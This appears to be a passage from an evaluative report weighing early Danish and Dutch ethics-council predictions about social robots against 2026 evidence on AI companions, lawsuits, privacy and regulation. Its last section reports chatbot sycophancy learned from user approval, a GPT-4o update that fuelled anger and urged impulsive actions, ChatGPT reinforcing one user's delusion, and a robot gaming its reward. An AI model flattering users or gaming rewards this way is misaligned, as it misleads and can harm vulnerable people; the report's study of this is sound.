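Moderate use over three or four weeks seems to have little effect on the social lives of people who did not seek out a companion, but the warnings were about people who live with a machine for years.

### A year with a companion, two weeks without an assistant

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Most of these were still using chatbots, and those who had used them most intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more at the end. More intensive use at the end was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which in turn was associated with lower wellbeing. After the researchers adjusted for time spent with people,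 the link between chatbot use and wellbeing was no longer significant.

This pattern is consistent with chatbots replacing human contact, but surveying people twice, a year apart, does not establish the cause here. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use, so the central link in their argument rests on data from a single point in time. Someone who lost friends during the year may have turned to Character.AI afterwards. Nearly two thirds of the original participants also did not answer the second survey. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026), who examined the order of events, found that loneliness and turning to AI for companionship each predicted the other.

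The best causal evidence on AI and human contact comes from taking AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly, and they worked about as many hours as before.

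Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness had grown slightly. This result is less reliable because about a third of the one-day group and a quarter of the two-week group did not answer the follow-up. Participants also knew they had given up AI, so some may have made a point of seeing friends or reported what they thought the researchers hoped for.

The participants were mostly people who used ChatGPT for work and information. Only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so the experiment is not about AI companions. The explanation that some participants gave is still relevant. About 8% of the replies to an open question mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that the person would otherwise have sought from AI. This resembles the Council's point that company often grows out of a practical need, as when a carer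 chats while helping someone to wash. The experiment also gives little support to the hope that time saved by machines goes to other people, since participants did about as much work without AI and spent more time with others.

### Replacement by choice

Many people turn to a chatbot for company without a care manager deciding it for them. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adult internet users make significant emotional or social use of AI.

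*Chatten som fortrolig* ("The chat as confidant"; Kessing, Schmidt and Tønnesen, 2026), published by VIVE, Denmark's national research centre for welfare, reports interviews with 23 people aged 18 to 33 who used ChatGPT for social and emotional support. They liked that they could correct a misunderstanding without hurting anyone, that ChatGPT would not judge them, and that they did not have to deal with its feelings. One woman with depression, whom the researchers call Eva, wrote to ChatGPT partly so that her family would not have to worry about her. The Council had feared that relatives would feel less obliged to care for each other, but in this case Eva herself relieved her family of some of that care, apparently without consulting them.

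The interviewees said that ChatGPT could not replace people. Support from a friend or partner meant more to them because it came from someone who really wished them well, and several would take a serious problem to a professional. However, they are a poor sample for studying whether ChatGPT replaces human contact. They volunteered, most were in higher education, and several had seen a psychologist. People who had withdrawn from others would be less likely to answer a poster asking for an interview.

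Many others turn to a chatbot when they have little human help for it to replace. Kessing and colleagues mention long waiting lists for treatment, and young people who are put off by stigma or cost or don't know where to go. Strandell thinks AI may reach young people who lack good relationships or enough professional support. In the Gallup study, lacking a trusted adult outside the family was the characteristic most closely linked to having no friendships of any kind. For someone in that position, a chatbot at first adds to the contact they have.

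Talking to a chatbot can even lead to human help. Dagmar, 18, had become afraid that a violent former boyfriend would find her. ChatGPT urged her to contact a psychiatrist, and she was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Olivia, 21, received similar advice during a severe crisis and did not follow it, though she found ChatGPT's presence comforting. Kessing and colleagues rightly refuse to generalise from either case.

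Shortages therefore matter much as the Council expected, but the process is different. When a health service leaves a gap, patients can fill it themselves, usually with a commercial product that the service neither bought nor approved. No manager has to make a decision that staff or relatives could challenge, and people who are getting by with a chatbot may drop off the waiting list.

### Selfishness and social skill

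There is much less evidence about how users treat other people. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time with others and dependence, while Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing and time with others in person. A user could score well on all of these measures and still treat people inconsiderately.

In one of the Danish interviews, Esther, 30, describes the kind of relationship that worried the Council. She said that with ChatGPT you can be as selfish as you like, because there is no other person to take into account. But she said this while describing how careful she is with friends. She watches for signs that she has talked too long about her former boyfriend, and part of ChatGPT's appeal is that she doesn't have to do this with it. An adult can evidently keep the two kinds of conversation apart, but the Council asked whether a child can.

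Opinion on that question has hardly changed. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), an interview for UNICEF, discusses companion apps that offer children unconditional acceptance. Samia Firmino, who examined 11 of them in depth, warns that they may foster narcissistic traits and make it harder to learn the skills that come from disagreement. Her warning closely matches the concerns raised in Denmark in 2009 and in the Netherlands in 2012. Her evidence comes from how the apps behave, though, and she did not measure changes in children.

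One small study tested whether children carry habits over from a machine to people. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Alexis Hiniker and colleagues had 22 children aged five to ten talk to an animated character that sometimes slowed its speech. The children learned to speed it up by saying a nonsense word. Most later used the word on a parent who spoke slowly, but few used it on a researcher they hardly knew. Habits learned from a machine can therefore reach human conversation, but the children seem to have treated the word as a family joke and judged where it would be welcome, which is far from egoistic behavior.

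The Danish interviews suggest that ChatGPT can either help or harm in a quarrel. Anne-Sofie, 23, asked it for a friend's side of an argument and became less angry. Johanne, 27, showed her boyfriend its answers as proof that she was right, which made the argument two against one. Mathias, 24, used it to polish messages to women he did not want to meet again. He may have been learning to reject people kindly, or avoiding having to learn how.

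Johanne's case resembles a finding in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Some of them discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot flattered them became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the fear in the Rathenau preface. But the experiments measured intentions straight after a conversation, and they tested the effect of flattery, whereas the preface was concerned with lack of practice, which would be harder to correct by redesigning the chatbot.

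The hopeful claim in the preface has some support too. Brian Scassellati and colleagues (2018) put a social robot in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month, and it played social games with them for half an hour a day. Afterwards the children were better at sharing attention with an adult, even without the robot. With 12 children and no comparison group, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, and it applies to a robot built for teaching that worked with the child and a carer together.

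### Whether the young are more exposed

A Danish survey that Kessing and colleagues cite found that 234 of 1,599 upper-secondary pupils, or 14.6%, had friendship-like conversations with chatbots. But it concluded that pupils saw the chatbots mostly as tools for handling problems. Similarly, only 21% of respondents to the Swedish survey agreed at all that they could talk to AI like a friend, while 78% agreed that using it for all sorts of things is risky.

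Strandell concludes that AI mostly complements young people's human relationships. This is plausible, but the survey asked only whether they had ever used AI in these ways, not how often or whether they now saw less of their friends. It therefore couldn't detect a small minority who had largely replaced other people with AI.

Age differences in the Swedish data are mostly small, with one exception. Among 15- and 16-year-olds, 27% completely rejected the idea that it is easier to ask AI than a real person about difficult things, compared with 44% of 23- and 24-year-olds. Strandell suggests that younger people may be more comfortable confiding in AI because they have grown up with it. They may also just find it harder to raise awkward subjects with adults, as teenagers did before chatbots, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Firmino adds that children are more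 likely than adults to treat chatbots as human, which would fit the Council's view that pretence misleads children more.

This evidence doesn't show that young people suffer more harm than adults. The trials that could show harm mostly involved adults, and the surveys of young people can't show cause. Kessing and colleagues had hoped to interview people from the age of 15, but their youngest participant was 18, and the Swedish and Gallup samples include no one under 15. The Council's warning about development concerned children who are still learning how relationships work, and the evidence on them is little more than Hiniker's study of 22 children.

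### Verdicts

The claims about selfishness and social skill get the verdict that the rule set out earlier requires when nobody has collected the right evidence.

| Claim | Whose claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Care managers short of money will use machines to cut human care | Det Etiske Råd | Cannot be judged for Denmark; Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more carers |
| Machines that people relate to will reduce human contact | Det Etiske Råd | Partly borne out: giving up AI assistants slightly increased contact, but for companions there is only a correlation |
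| Relatives will feel less obliged to care for each other | Det Etiske Råd | Cannot be judged |
| If machines take over bodily care, human care will come to mean company and conversation | Det Etiske Råd | Cannot be judged: machines have taken over little bodily care, and chatbots entered conversation first |
| One-sided relationships with machines make people more self-centred | Det Etiske Råd, from several researchers | Cannot be judged |
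| Too much contact with social machines erodes social skills | Critics cited in the preface to Royakkers and colleagues | Cannot be judged: one experiment found less willingness to repair quarrels, but because of flattery |
| Robots can help autistic people learn social skills | Preface to Royakkers and colleagues | Partly borne out, in a small trial without a comparison group |
| Children and young people are most exposed | Det Etiske Råd | Partly borne out: many use AI for company and the youngest are less reluctant to confide in it, but greater harm cannot be judged |

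## Privacy, liability and rules for the market: what became of the recommendations

Lawmakers made rules for chatbots before there was better evidence about children. Sixteen American states passed such laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the technology commission that advises Virginia's legislature. The European Union and China also have rules that apply to AI companions. Det Etiske Råd had advised lawmakers in the same three areas: who is responsible for a machine that learns, how much it may share about its user, and how companies sell such machines to children and young people. Whether this advice was right is a separate question from whether it influenced the rules, because good advice can have no effect and a rule that matches it can come about for unrelated reasons.

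### Who pays when a machine has learned something wrong

A robot that learns by imitation will sometimes do things its maker never programmed. The Danish members asked whether this freed the maker from responsibility, since the product was meant to learn in flexible and unpredictable ways. They answered that responsibility does not require full control. They noted that parents are to some extent responsible for what their children do, and that a factory owner is responsible for accidents at work, even those the owner did not cause and could not have foreseen.

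The Council left open whether the maker or the owner should pay when a robot grips someone's arm. It tried to make such incidents rare by asking for precise and restrictive rules on the "purely physical" abilities of home robots, tests of how they learn, sense and move, and extra safety rules where users have dementia.

Rules for physical machines have moved in this direction. An international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, appeared in 2014. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, sets requirements for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. So far these rules protect few people at home, because few homes have such a robot.

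In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over chatbot conversations that she said had harmed her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected that argument "at least for now" and let the case go ahead, The Star reported in *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025).

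The judge also had to decide whether an app can be a product. American law often imposes strict liability for defective products, under which the injured person must show a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. Strict liability is the closest legal equivalent to the Council's factory owner. The order, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it.

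A missing age check is clearly a matter of product design, while the opinions of an invented character are clearly speech. Many complaints fall between the two. A chatbot's flattery, for example, looks like a design defect because it results from how the company trained the chatbot, but it consists entirely of words.

*The Listener's First Amendment*, a law journal article, reads the order narrowly. In its account, the judge treated the app as a product for that stage of the case without holding that it is one, and declined to accept a language model's output as speech because the company had not explained why it should count. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed either point. In May 2025, a Georgia judge took a different approach in a defamation case in which ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler, applying the ordinary rules for publishers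 and finding for OpenAI.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the same issues for a general assistant. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed it in August 2025, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated it with similar cases so that one judge could handle them jointly. There were twelve in all, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026 a federal ruling in a related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, required OpenAI to go on defending that case while the state courts dealt with theirs, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. Neither the coordination nor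 the federal ruling implies anything about who is right.

Of the eight cases that the lawyers described when they asked for coordination, five concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The dead were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The extra safety rules that the Danish Council proposed for people who cannot reason fully would not obviously have covered the three adults.

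Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October 2026 and expected them to join the San Francisco proceeding. The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from AEI, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, lists the questions of whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech, whether it caused a death that may have had many causes, and whether the First Amendment protects its output. If the First Amendment does protect it, most of these claims would probably fail.

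Making it too easy to win lawsuits against AI developers could also leave users worse off in some ways. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and argues that broad liability would lead companies to restrict what their models can say. One of the young Danes in the VIVE interviews got a diagnosis after ChatGPT urged her to contact a psychiatrist, and a company that strongly feared lawsuits might have its chatbot avoid such subjects altogether.

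State governments have avoided part of the problem by suing under consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and a federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. The main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A court can decide whether a company misled parents without first deciding whether a chatbot's sentences are speech. Texas has brought a similar suit (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

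The eight states also cite the models' flattery and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to make users dependent. This is what the Danish Council called pretence. The Council treated it purely as an ethical matter and did not mention it in its advice on liability.

### The European answer

The EU has answered the Council's question more directly than American courts have. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and defines software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker who keeps control through updates cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later.

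The Council's learning robot fits these rules well. If the technology is so complex that a claimant would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, the court can presume it. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so depression diagnosed by a doctor can count, but sadness about a change in a companion's personality probably cannot.

It is less clear whether the directive covers harm done by words. Its preamble says that information, such as the content of media files or e-books, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company can argue that a harmful answer is also information, and a claimant can reply that a newspaper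 column doesn't adapt itself to one reader over several months. European courts will have to choose between these arguments, much as the judge in Florida had to. A separate EU proposal on claims that AI developers were at fault might have helped claimants, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The Danish parliament could not have done much about this in 2010, because EU law already fixed the main rules on strict liability for products and left member states little room to change them. The Council could have asked the Danish government to press for reform in Brussels, but its recommendation doesn't mention the EU.

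The Council's method has lasted better than the particular limit it proposed. It wanted to restrict what a machine can do to people, whatever the machine has learned, and some companies now do this with young users. JCOTS reports that Google's safeguards stop its chatbot from simulating intimacy with minors, expressing personal needs or acting as their companion. Character.AI banned open-ended conversations for minors in 2025. Limits on language are harder to build than physical limits, such as a motor too weak to break an arm, because developers cannot predict every answer a model will give. JCOTS also cites evidence that safeguards can fail in long conversations.

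### Intimate data that users type themselves

Det Etiske Råd started from the view that social robots raised no new privacy questions but would bring the old ones into the home. A robot that learns its user's habits could record visits to the toilet, the number of guests or the hours spent watching a particular television channel. It could then pass this information on, much as a cookie lets an online shop target its offers.

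The Council recommended that social robots have as little access to outside systems as possible, with strict security for any that store sensitive information. Otherwise, the robots should largely come under the same rules as computers and the internet. The Council also mentioned the possibility of requiring robots to handle intimate information like an ordinary computer, so that nothing left the machine unless the user operated an interface to send it, but it did not firmly demand this. Members admitted that a robot would be far more useful with a good connection.

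The popular chatbots have no offline version. The model runs on the company's computers, so each message the user sends leaves their home. Small language models can run on a personal computer, but few people use them for company.

The Council's condition of manual transfer fits chatbots even worse. It assumes that a machine observes its user, who later decides what to pass on. In a chat, anything the user tells the machine also goes to the company. Every message would therefore satisfy the condition, including one about a violent partner or thoughts of suicide, and the company would end up with more intimate material than a robot could gather by counting toilet visits.

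What happens to users' data depends mainly on company policy. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) compared the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six used people's conversations to train their models by default. Users could opt out only where the company allowed it. Products sold for romance looked worse. The Mozilla Foundation reviewed 11 of them in 2024 and concluded that all but one might share or sell personal data.

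Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. It says it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion, and the change did not apply in the EU or Britain. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 and says advertisers cannot see the conversations. The Council's comparison with cookies has therefore held up, although the information comes from what people write rather than from sensors in the home.

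American courts have said little about this so far. Batt (2026) reports in *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* that a plaintiff withdrew a lawsuit alleging that Perplexity, Meta and Google had disclosed chatbot transcripts to help with targeting. On 13 October 2026 a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action over how OpenAI obtains children's data. Bernard and Hendrix note that data collection, particularly from minors, also recurs in the states' complaints, and that Montana's suit relies partly on the state's privacy law.

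### The Italian case against Replika

Italy acted much earlier. In February 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. The Garante's reasoning began with the fact that Replika did not check users' ages. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and Replika's developer, Luka, could not rely on a contract with minors because Italian law does not allow them to enter into such a contract.

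The Garante fined Luka five million euros in 2025. It found that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for processing personal data when the order was issued, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had lacked any means of checking users' ages. It also opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model behind the chatbot.

This case supports the Council's view that rules for computers and the internet would deal with many of the problems. The Garante was probably the first public authority to restrict a companion chatbot, and it did so without a law on companions. Privacy law let it ask whether Luka could lawfully process a teenager's confessions, but addressed only indirectly whether a teenager should have an artificial partner. More than two years also passed between the order and the fine.

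Chinese regulators have come closest to the idea behind manual transfer. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft requires companies to get users' separate consent before training models on their conversations. Users can then talk to the machine without agreeing to everything the company might do with the conversation, which restores the second decision that a chat window removes.

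### Sixteen years to the first rules on companions

The Council's only advice on selling robots to the young was to watch developments and possibly regulate the market. The table shows the number of years between the Council's vote in November 2009 and the date each rule began, or will begin, to apply.

| Rule | Adopted | Applies from | Years since the vote | Protection for the young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
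| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2024 | February 2025 | 15 | Covers harmful manipulation that exploits a person's age |
| New York's companion law | May 2025 | November 2025 | 16 | None specific to minors |
| California's SB 243 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 16 | Break reminders, and limits on sexual content |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | April 2026 | July 2026 | Nearly 17 | Special rules for minors |
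| EU AI Act, duty to disclose | 2024 | August 2026 | Nearly 17 | Same duty for all ages |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | 2025 | August 2030 | Nearly 21 | Makers must consider children's mental health in connected toys |

New York was the first American state to pass rules specifically for chatbots. According to JCOTS, the law requires companies that operate AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts. It also requires regular reminders that the companion is not human.

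California's SB 243 goes further. Operators need a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must keep sexually explicit material from these users. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after lawmakers made changes the industry had asked for, such as exempting smart speakers and video games. Connecticut, Georgia, Washington and other states nevertheless used the law as a model in 2026.

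The United States had passed no federal law on chatbots by August 2026. The House had approved one bill, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and remind minors to take breaks. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would bar minors from AI companions. The AI LEAD Act, described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, would apply product liability law to AI systems and so settle by statute one of the questions in the Garcia case.

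The EU's duty to disclose requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This does little for someone who knowingly chooses an AI companion. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities may offer more protection. When the European Commission proposed the ban in 2021, it gave the example of a toy with a voice assistant that encourages children to behave dangerously, which is similar to the dolls and robot pets the Danish members had in mind. But a regulator has to show that the system distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This is not easy to show because there is still little evidence on children and AI companions.

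China's final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft would have required a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship, and a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also included a requirement that companies recognise and respond to signs of emotional dependence. On paper, these rules most directly address what the Council wrote about. They also expose more of people's private conversations to companies that answer to the Chinese state, since nobody can detect dependence without examining what users say.

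Counting sixteen years from 2010 overstates the delay, because the Council had not asked for a law, and one passed then would have regulated only a few toys. It is fairer to count from September 2022, when Character.AI opened to the public. New York's rules took effect about three years later. That was quick compared with social media, on which American states have only begun to pass specific laws within the last three years, according to JCOTS.

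The Council's advice was less useful on whom to regulate. It dealt with robots that companies market to the young, but many teenagers use general-purpose products for companionship. JCOTS cites a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds who use AI companions, in which 78% preferred ChatGPT for companionship. A rule about marketing to the young would miss most of them. A law that covers only products sold as companions might miss them too, and JCOTS concludes that distinguishing these products from general-purpose ones makes little sense for policy.

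Here the Danish definition of relationship technology would have helped, because it depends on how people use a product, not on how the maker sells it. The definition covers ChatGPT when a teenager uses it as a friend, but not when the teenager asks for algebra help. Lawmakers would still need to turn this into a test that a company can apply in advance, which is hard when people use one program in both ways. One of two Virginia bills avoided the difficulty by covering nearly any chatbot with at least 500,000 monthly users.

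### Whether anyone acted on the early reports

The Danish booklet did reach its four parliamentary committees, but this proves only delivery, since committees receive many documents they never discuss.

The rules that followed can readily be explained in other ways. JCOTS attributes the American laws to the rapid growth in chatbot use and to reports of harm, including several suicides. California's governor signed SB 243 a year after Garcia sued. Italy's Garante applied a general privacy law. None of these steps required a Danish ethics council, though advice can also have a slower influence, through people who carry ideas from one institution to another.

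CERNA's report on robots helped train some of the people who gave the French government early advice about companions, though it did not produce a law on them. In 2019 the government had a national committee on digital ethics set up on a trial basis. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the committee published an opinion on conversational agents, or chatbots, which dealt with emotional attachment and with chatbots that imitate the dead. Alexei Grinbaum and Laurence Devillers, who had both worked on the CERNA report, helped write the opinion.

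The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with far more members than the EU, commissioned an expert report from the Dutch Rathenau Instituut. Rinie van Est, who co-wrote *Overal robots*, prepared it with Joost Gerritsen, and they proposed a right to meaningful human contact. In April 2017 the Assembly recommended that older and disabled people in care be able to choose contact with a human being instead of a robot. This is very close to the Danish Council's advice that people in care should largely decide whether they have contact with a human or a robot. The Dutch report is the best-documented case of an early adviser shaping an official text, but governments are free to ignore the Assembly's recommendations.

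In February 2017 the European Parliament also adopted a resolution on robots. Parliament asked for new liability rules, drew attention to emotional bonds between robots and vulnerable people, and wanted robots to be identifiable as robots. The last point resembles the British principle of transparency, but the drafters may not have taken it from there, because many groups of experts had proposed something similar by then.

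Denmark itself eventually got a body that follows new technology from an ethical point of view, as the Council had wanted, when the government set up a Data Ethics Council in 2019. That body grew out of an expert group on companies' use of data, so its creation is not evidence of the Council's influence.

### Advice that a politician could use

The subtitle of the Rathenau Instituut's book refers to the automation of everything "from love to death". Its summary for politicians makes four recommendations: develop a policy vision on robots, seek an international ban on autonomous armed robots, make driver-assistance systems compulsory, and think about robots in care. None concerns machines as companions. The summary raises the question of whether people want robots to entertain older people with dementia, but does not answer it.

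Privacy and liability appear mainly in connection with care, where the Institute feared that unresolved questions could hinder a successful introduction. Nothing in the summary would have prompted a member of parliament to consider lonely teenagers talking to machines.

One of the four recommendations did become law. The summary singled out intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the limit, and the EU has required it in every new car sold since July 2024. The European version is milder than the summary's, which forces drivers to obey the limit. The EU may well have acted without Dutch advice, since road safety researchers had been promoting the idea for years. But the recommendation was probably easier to turn into law because it named a device and because an authority already approved every new car model.

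The advice on companions, to "possibly regulate the market", did not specify what a law should require, and no authority inspected toys or software for their effect on a child's emotional development. It is hard to blame the Council for the lack of an inspecting authority, but it could have made its advice more specific, for instance by proposing that companies get an ethics committee's approval before selling relationship technology to children, as it wanted researchers to do before trials with Paro.

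### Verdicts

The verdicts apply to the factual claims behind the advice. The last column lists the rules that now cover the same problem, whether or not the advisers had any part in them.

| Claim behind the advice | Whose claim | Verdict | Rules by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that learn will cause harm their makers did not foresee, and it will be unclear who answers for it | Det Etiske Råd | Partly borne out: the disputes came over chatbots, and courts have yet to decide whether they caused the harm | Revised EU directive; open in American courts |
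| Limits on physical abilities will prevent serious harm by a machine that has learned something wrong | Det Etiske Råd | Cannot be judged for home robots, which are rare; no help against harm through words | EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 |
| Machines that people relate to can store intimate information and pass it on | Det Etiske Råd | Borne out, through conversation more than observation | EU privacy law, which Italy applied to Replika |
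| Letting intimate data out only by the user's own act would protect the user | Det Etiske Råd, as an idea | Not borne out for chatbots, where every message is such an act | Separate consent for training, in China's draft |
| Rules for computers and the internet can largely cover these machines | Det Etiske Råd | Partly borne out: they were enough for Italy to act, but other lawmakers wanted special rules | Both kinds exist |
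| Children and young people may turn out to need protection in this market | Det Etiske Råd | Partly borne out: lawmakers in several countries concluded that they do, on thin evidence of harm | California, China, other American states and the EU |
| Unsettled privacy and liability questions could hold back care robots | Rathenau Instituut | Cannot be judged: cost and the need for staff supervision held them back anyway | General EU rules |

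## Problems the reports did not raise

The eight American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 complained, among other things, that its models flatter users. Det Etiske Råd did not warn Danish lawmakers about machines that agree too readily, and checking whether the council's claims were correct cannot reveal this omission.

### How to look for an omission

The scorer lists the problems that courts, companies and researchers have documented since 2022 before reading the old reports, because someone who starts from the reports will mostly notice gaps close to the topics they cover. Borrowing part of the list from someone else helps. Knox and colleagues describe four potentially harmful traits of AI companions in detail and fourteen more briefly, which they collected from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction. They did not test the causal links they propose, so a trait belongs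 on the list only if other evidence shows that it occurs.

The scorer then describes each problem as a process, such as "a machine repeats whatever its user rewards", because a search for today's terms would miss a passage about the same process in a toy. In *Overal robots*, Cleverbot appears in the introduction, ELIZA in the chapter on home robots, and research on young people's phones in the conclusion. The scorer needs to read at least those chapters and the one on care before calling a problem absent from the book.

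A passage is a near miss if it describes a harm or the process that leads to it, but not both. It does not count as a warning, because a politician who read it would not have learned of the danger, but it shows how much the ethics body already knew.

A percentage of problems missed would mean little, because splitting one problem into several would change the figure. The comparison below uses only the Danish and Dutch texts, because CERNA's instructions are broad enough to cover almost any problem on the list.

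### Flattery learned from approval

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots trained on user approval to agree with people and flatter them, even when this makes their answers less accurate or their advice worse. Developers ask people to compare a chatbot's replies, train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well with the second model. If people prefer replies that agree with them, those replies score higher.

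In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic and often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. In the comparisons that developers use for training, a reply was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one.

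On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the problem of sycophancy obvious to the public. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, among other changes, and together the changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, which by its own account had pleased users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

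Withdrawing one update did not end sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues also compared eleven leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the advisers did, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone. Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use that model again. A company that relies on user ratings will therefore tend to make its product more sycophantic unless it measures sycophancy separately.

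Royakkers and colleagues describe the same process in a toy. The more cuddles a Furby got for a behaviour, the more often it repeated that behaviour. In the introduction to their book, they also explain how learning from rewards can go wrong. Engineers in Delft tried to teach a two-legged robot called Leo to walk by penalising it for falling, and Leo learned to avoid falls by putting a leg behind its neck. Rewarding good walking worked better but produced strange gaits until the engineers also rewarded low energy use. The book does not connect the two examples, but together they suggest that a machine rewarded for pleasing people may find ways of pleasing them that nobody wanted.

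It also contains an opposing argument from the philosopher Dylan Evans, who thought that people want a reliable friend but lose interest in one whose devotion is absolute. If so, a flattering machine would soon bore its owner. Cheng's participants wanted to come back, but they had only short conversations, so Evans could still be right about a companion that someone keeps for several years.

### Delusions and suicidal crises

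A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. If a user makes a strange claim and the model accepts it, its later replies build on that acceptance. A sycophantic model can therefore reinforce a false belief for weeks.

The New York Times described such a case in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of psychosis, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with dangerous applications. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him. He began to doubt the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which had no access to the earlier conversation and replied that the theory was almost certainly false. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran an automated classifier on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and found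 unwavering agreement in more than 85% of them.

By November 2025 the same newspaper had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists find such cases through relatives, lawyers and online forums, so the count is a poor measure of how common they are. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had suggested in a 2023 journal editorial that talking to something that seems human, while knowing that it is not, could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched the records of some 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found a few dozen whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. Clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, so this is probably an undercount, but it is not evidence of an epidemic.

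OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide each year, so a product with so many users will reach many of them.

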